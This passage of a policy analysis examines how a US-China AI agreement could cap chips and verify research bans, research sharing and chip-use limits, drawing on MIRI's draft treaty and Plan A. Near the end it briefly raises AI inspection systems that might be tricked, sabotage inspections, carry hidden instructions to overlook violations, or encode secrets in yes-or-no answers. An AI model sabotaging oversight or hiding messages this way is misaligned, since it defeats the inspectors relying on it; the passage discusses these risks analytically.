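Chinese officials have tended to see proposed limits as attempts to keep China behind. At the first American-Chinese talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, then Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also said they saw extreme risks from frontier AI as somewhat abstract.

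Beijing's position in September 2026 had some of the same elements. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that China says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, says China sees the main problem as a "zero sum" American attitude aimed at widening the gap. India made a related objection to the nuclear test ban.

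Beijing's fear that a cap would lock in China's disadvantage is more justified for some caps than for others. A cap that held each state at its present number of chips would preserve the American lead in hardware. An equal cap would remove that lead, and China would then only have to fear a lasting disadvantage in methods, which may be small or may not exist.

American officials are reluctant for the opposite reason, because an equal cap would take away the advantage they are surest of. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. He said they see a winner-takes-all race that the United States must win by moving faster. The two governments began their dialogue in September, but that month even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief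 executive, who wants the industry to pace its progress, wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger".

Americans are also suspicious of Chinese claims of weakness. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind, and Washington later regrets them, as with China's entry into the World Trade Organization. In this case the claim may be sincere. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, says leaders of China's top laboratories have openly complained about their shortage of compute, and some have said they may never catch up. But because methods are hidden, American negotiators could not easily tell whether a state short of chips was also behind in know-how.

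Sheehan thinks that binding agreements between the United States and China are probably not possible now. He also argues against letting China trade safety commitments for looser American chip controls, and says the United States should walk away if that is all Chinese officials want. An equal cap set above China's present stock would involve such a trade, since China could not soon fill its allowance without foreign chips. A cap at or below that stock would require no chip sales to China, but the United States would have to give up most of its own chips.

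## Can an agreement account for advantages that chip counts miss?

An equal cap could leave one state able to break out much sooner than the other, so an agreement might need terms beyond a chip count. The two states could restrict research, share it, control how declared chips are used, or set the common limit so low that even a state with much better methods would need a long time to break out. Of these, only sharing research would directly shrink an existing lead.

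| Approach | What the other side learns | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict research | Who is working on what | Lost research and close monitoring of scientists | Methods known before signing, and small experiments |
| Share research | The methods themselves | The leader gives up secrets, and hidden projects benefit | Methods that a state finds and keeps outside the shared system |
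| Limit what declared chips may do | What kind of work the chips are doing | Inspectors on site and fewer permitted uses | Undeclared chips |
| Lower the common limit | Nothing about methods | Both states give up useful chips | Any lead larger than the limit allows for |

### Restricting research

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 relies heavily on research restrictions. It is meant to prevent anyone, possibly for decades, from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body would organise inspections.

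Scher and colleagues argue that without limits on research, better methods would eventually force inspectors to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size might give inspectors very little warning.

The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run over unmonitored sites. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. A state could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research, so it could not avoid the ban by moving the work abroad.

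Developers could still train models using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but they would first have to show inspectors all their code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, would then have to check that the run used only techniques on an agreed list and approve it in writing.

Under that list, a state with a secret method would have to reveal it and get it approved before using it in a lawful run of this size. If the state preferred to save the method for a breakout, it could train with listed techniques, and inspectors would see nothing wrong and have no sign that the method existed.

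A research ban could still greatly slow the growth of such advantages. Scher guesses informally that legal penalties, stigma and lost investment would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If methods had been improving threefold a year and progress fell in proportion to effort, a cut to 10% would slow improvement to about 12% a year. A state starting with no lead would then need eight years, instead of just under ten months, to reach the multiplier of 2.4 that beat a 120-day response in the earlier example. If progress fell only with the square root of effort, the state would need two and a half years.

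Those figures may not apply to a government that breaks the treaty, which is the violator that matters most here. Prison sentences deter researchers who would be acting against their government's wishes, but a government that broke the treaty would protect its own researchers from punishment.

A ban also would not remove the lead that existed at signing. A state with a multiplier of 3 would keep it, and the follower could no longer lawfully do the research that might close the gap. India raised a similar objection to the nuclear test ban.

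### How could anyone check a research ban?

Scher's June 2026 catalogue lists 28 mechanisms that might help. Eight are for finding or preventing secret projects, 12 for monitoring declared organisations, and five for checking how declared chips are used. The other three would stop dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be best at exposing secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft would forbid retaliation, cancel any confidentiality contract that prevented a report, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. China restricts travel for some AI staff and their families, who might therefore find it hard to use that offer.

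Whistleblowers are more likely to expose large projects than small ones. If each member of a team of 148, the size of DeepSeek-V3's, independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 77%. For a team of ten looking for new methods, it would be less than 10%. These odds are illustrative, and a government would choose its most loyal researchers, who would be less likely to report.

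An agreement could let foreign officials interview researchers about their work since the ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. An official from the researcher's own country might sit in to prevent mistreatment, but that official's presence could make an honest witness afraid to speak.

Even so, inspectors might learn something from which researchers were missing. The draft would let them track where former frontier researchers work, and it would be suspicious if a group of experts all left for unexplained government jobs. The group worth tracking may be small. Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, who said in 2025, while heading an AI laboratory at Amazon, that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model.

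Resident auditors would see much more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. MIRI's draft would similarly place American and Chinese auditors in organisations that used to do frontier research, or whose lawful work looks much like it. But an auditor who could recognise a forbidden method could also explain it to people at home.

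AI-assisted code review might avoid some of that exposure. An AI system would read an organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to inspectors. Software companies already use AI to check code for bugs. But inspectors would have to be sure that the system received all the relevant code, that nobody could trick it into approving a violation, and that it was not itself trying to sabotage the inspection.

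Testing models for unexplained gains in capability, despite the limits described earlier, would be most useful where inspectors had little access to development.

Scher thinks some of these measures could start soon, including whistleblower channels, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements of compliance, though he expects signed statements to be ineffective against a capable violator. Chip-use verification still needs substantial research. The CIA and NSA require staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that these tests are reliable for screening.

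Probably only a whistleblower or a lucky search would expose small experiments. Barnett's catalogue suggests that about half of important past methods needed fewer than eight H100s. Eight of these chips cost about $250,000 in 2025 and draw 5.6 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric kettles. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate that satellites reliably find data centres only above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. MIRI's draft would let people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, so someone could run a banned experiment on chips they were allowed to have.

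A small team would still want to confirm that its method works in a larger run, and inspectors would have a better chance of detecting the method there. They could check every training run on monitored chips for new techniques. Scher considers these checks especially valuable because a secret project with few chips of its own would be tempted to use declared ones.

The draft also provides for short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in each country. But each inspection requires consensus on the Executive Council, so while the United States and China were its only members, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a state cannot refuse a challenge inspection, although no state has ever requested one.

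### Sharing research

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a proposal for joint American and Chinese regulation of frontier AI. It considers four ways to treat research.

Under its preferred option, total research transparency, nearly all the code, experiments and training runs of frontier projects would be public at once. Trained models and some data would stay inside the research data centres, which could send out only about a megabyte of data a second. This limit would protect models but not methods. Even using the whole connection, a thief would need nearly 12 days to extract a one-terabyte model, but only a fraction of a second to extract a few hundred lines of training code.

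Filtered transparency would put researchers, their chips, and American and Chinese auditors inside a guarded site, and only reports that both governments had approved would leave it. However, the researchers could still go home and describe what they had learned. The third option, algorithmic security, would prevent this by keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their communications. Each government would then have to trust auditors who could tell it very little. The fourth option, a ban on AI research that needs a lot of compute, resembles MIRI's plan.

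The AI Futures Project guesses that 67% of progress in methods would leak under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. It calls these guesses very rough and would like security experts to make their own.

To see what the guesses imply, suppose lawful research makes training ten times as efficient, while a state hides 10,000 H100s, about as many as satellites might miss. Without the new methods, the hidden chips would take 7.9 years to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP. The table measures progress on a logarithmic scale, so if 67% of the progress leaks, the hidden project's training becomes 10^0.67, or about 4.7, times as efficient.

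| Treatment of research | Share that leaks | Hidden project's gain | Length of hidden run | Lawful projects' remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 4.7x | 1.7 years | 2.1x |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 3.0x | 2.7 years | 3.4x |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.4x | 5.7 years | 7.2x |

Openness would narrow the gap in methods, but it would also make a hidden stock of chips much more dangerous. Openness might also slow progress, because a company that had to share each new method immediately would have less reason to race to develop it. But openness would have to cut the tenfold gain to about 1.6-fold for the hidden project to gain as little as it would under algorithmic security.

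The AI Futures Project recommends total transparency anyway, because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. If outsiders could see how companies train their models, they could challenge a government's mistakes and a company's excuses. The project would deal with leaks mainly by limiting how many new methods anyone develops, so this plan also depends on research limits.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that if all research were open, outsiders could look for risks themselves. When METR studied the risks at several AI companies, it had to decide in advance what to ask and justify each question. It could not simply ask the companies to describe their training in detail. Company lawyers reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove anything they did not want published. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's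 security by asking the staff whether they knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the plans.

She also thinks it would be very hard to achieve. Companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would have to give up "a huge chunk" of its lead over China. She expects governments to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

How much the United States would lose from an exchange depends on how much of its lead comes from methods. The rough calculation in the previous section put American methods between one month behind Chinese methods and two months ahead. If that is right, the United States would lose little and might even gain. But it could not be sure of this before seeing China's methods, and Trump has already said he does not want to open American work to China.

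### Limiting what declared chips may do

An agreement could leave secret methods alone and make it hard to use them on declared chips. MIRI's draft would require all clusters larger than 16 H100s to be in declared facilities within 120 days. Inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to tell whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. If the inspectors could not tell, the chips would have to stay off.

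Slow network connections could make some of this checking unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. A model running on one group needs to send out only text. Training one large model across many groups would require the chips to repeatedly exchange updates for all its parameters over the slow links.

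For a model with 100 billion parameters, one exchange at two bytes per parameter transfers 200 gigabytes. If each chip produces 500 tokens a second, as assumed earlier, and a token takes four bytes, 128 chips produce about 0.26 megabytes of text a second. A link that could carry only that much would need nine days for a single exchange, and a training run may need many thousands of exchanges. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code.

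Developers might find ways to train with much less communication, which is one reason MIRI's draft would ban research on such methods. The chips within a group could also train a smaller model together. At 40% of their rated speed, 128 H100s would perform 10^22 FLOP in a little over two days and 10^24 in about seven and a half months.

Slow links would not stop a state from using AI models as researchers either. To prevent this, Scher suggests letting declared chips run only approved models. He prefers a list of permitted models to a list of forbidden ones because testers cannot reliably show that an unknown model is incapable of AI research. Such a rule would prevent a state from running a secret, stronger model on its declared chips during years of apparent compliance.

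It would also be hard to enforce. Developers can remove research material from a model's training data or train the model to refuse research tasks, but neither method is reliable. Enforcement would then require proof of which model each chip was running, which is difficult to get with today's proprietary hardware and software. Scher's closest precedent is the copy protection that companies put on films and software, which has a poor record.

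Still, close monitoring could make up for a large lead even if no one measured it. In one version of the earlier example, inspectors took 90 days on average to find a violation and the other side took 30 to respond. If a state had to disable cameras or expel inspectors before it could start training, the other side might know within a day. Detection and response would then take 31 days instead of 120, and the multiplier a violator needed to finish first would rise from 2.4 to 9.3. This assumes the other side can respond within 30 days, which may be optimistic for a dispute between two nuclear powers.

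None of this applies to undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to known smaller companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. MIRI's draft would also allow less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres. A government would have good reason to hide a forbidden project there.

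### Lowering the common limit

The two states could also choose a limit that is safe even if one of them has a secret advantage. As in the Iran deal, they would start with the time they need. They would then agree on the largest multiplier they considered plausible and work out how many chips that allows.

In the earlier example, a state without a lead needed 289 days to break out with 100,000 H100s. To guarantee that breakout would take at least 120 days even for a state with a multiplier of 10, both states would have to cut to about 24,000. If methods kept improving threefold a year and the governments reviewed the cap annually, the cap would have to start at about 8,000 and fall to about 2,700 after a year.

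This approach does not require a state to reveal anything about its methods. But because the multiplier is uncertain, both states would lose some medical research, software and other lawful uses of chips. If the true multiplier were only 2, a cap of about 120,000 would have been enough.

A low cap also makes hidden chips more important. An undeclared site with 10,000 H100s adds 10% to an allowance of 100,000 but more than doubles an allowance of 8,000. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones should work down to smaller amounts of compute, because inspectors can follow each chip individually. The states could therefore lower the cap only as far as they trusted their searches for hidden chips.

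MIRI's draft includes a procedure for lowering its limits quickly. The head of the technical body could immediately change the training thresholds, the size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto, so if either benefited from a new method, it could block approval and the old limit would return.

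The technical body would also have to know that a better method existed. It might learn this from a publication, a whistleblower or the medium-sized training runs it monitored. But a state that discovered a method in secret would have a strong incentive not to report it, because doing so would lower the state's own limit. Adjusting the threshold can therefore account only for known methods, so the initial safety margin has to cover any that remain hidden.

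### Can inspectors check a method without learning it?

The conflict Harack and colleagues describe between proving compliance and staying secure also arises outside AI. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider it the main obstacle to arms control. Information collected to monitor an agreement can also expose other military capabilities or targets, according to the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*.

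The conflict is sharper for AI methods than for weapons. An inspector at a missile base may learn where to aim but doesn't acquire a missile, whereas an inspector who understands a training method can take it home and use it. That would remove the advantage the inspection was meant to measure, so the leader would refuse a thorough inspection and the follower would welcome one.

MIRI's draft does little to resolve this. It bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training site, but they could still remember a method. The technical body would also have to pass all the information it received, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan risks leaking sensitive information and gives up the American lead in AI. They accept both drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence much worse.

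Automated inspection could reduce the leak. A state might load its training code onto a sealed computer, where an AI system approved by both sides would read it and report only whether the code used a forbidden technique. A thousand yes-or-no answers can carry at most 125 bytes. A corrupt inspection system could use them to hide a useful sentence, such as which setting makes a large run fail, but not a whole program.

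Scher and Thiergart describe several technologies that could support such a system. A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs only approved software and hides its data from outsiders. Some Nvidia chips already have one, but it may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one kind of tamper-resistant guard processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Most of the other technologies they reviewed would need years of development.

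Both states would also have to trust the AI inspector. If one built it, the other would suspect that it contained a hidden instruction to overlook certain violations. If they built it together, each would need to check the other's contributions, and nobody can yet read a model's parameters well enough to rule out every hidden behaviour.

A sealed computer might even measure a multiplier by training a model with each side's code on the same amount of compute, comparing the results and releasing only the ratio. This would solve one problem with the observed training test described earlier, because inspectors would not have to read the code. Privacy technology makes it safer for a state to be honest, but the state could still submit an old method and withhold its best one.

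Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for such technology until it is ready. This is reasonable for checking how chips are used, since someone who examines cables and power meters learns little about the training code. But checking the code itself this way would expose the method to more foreign inspectors, who could remember it.
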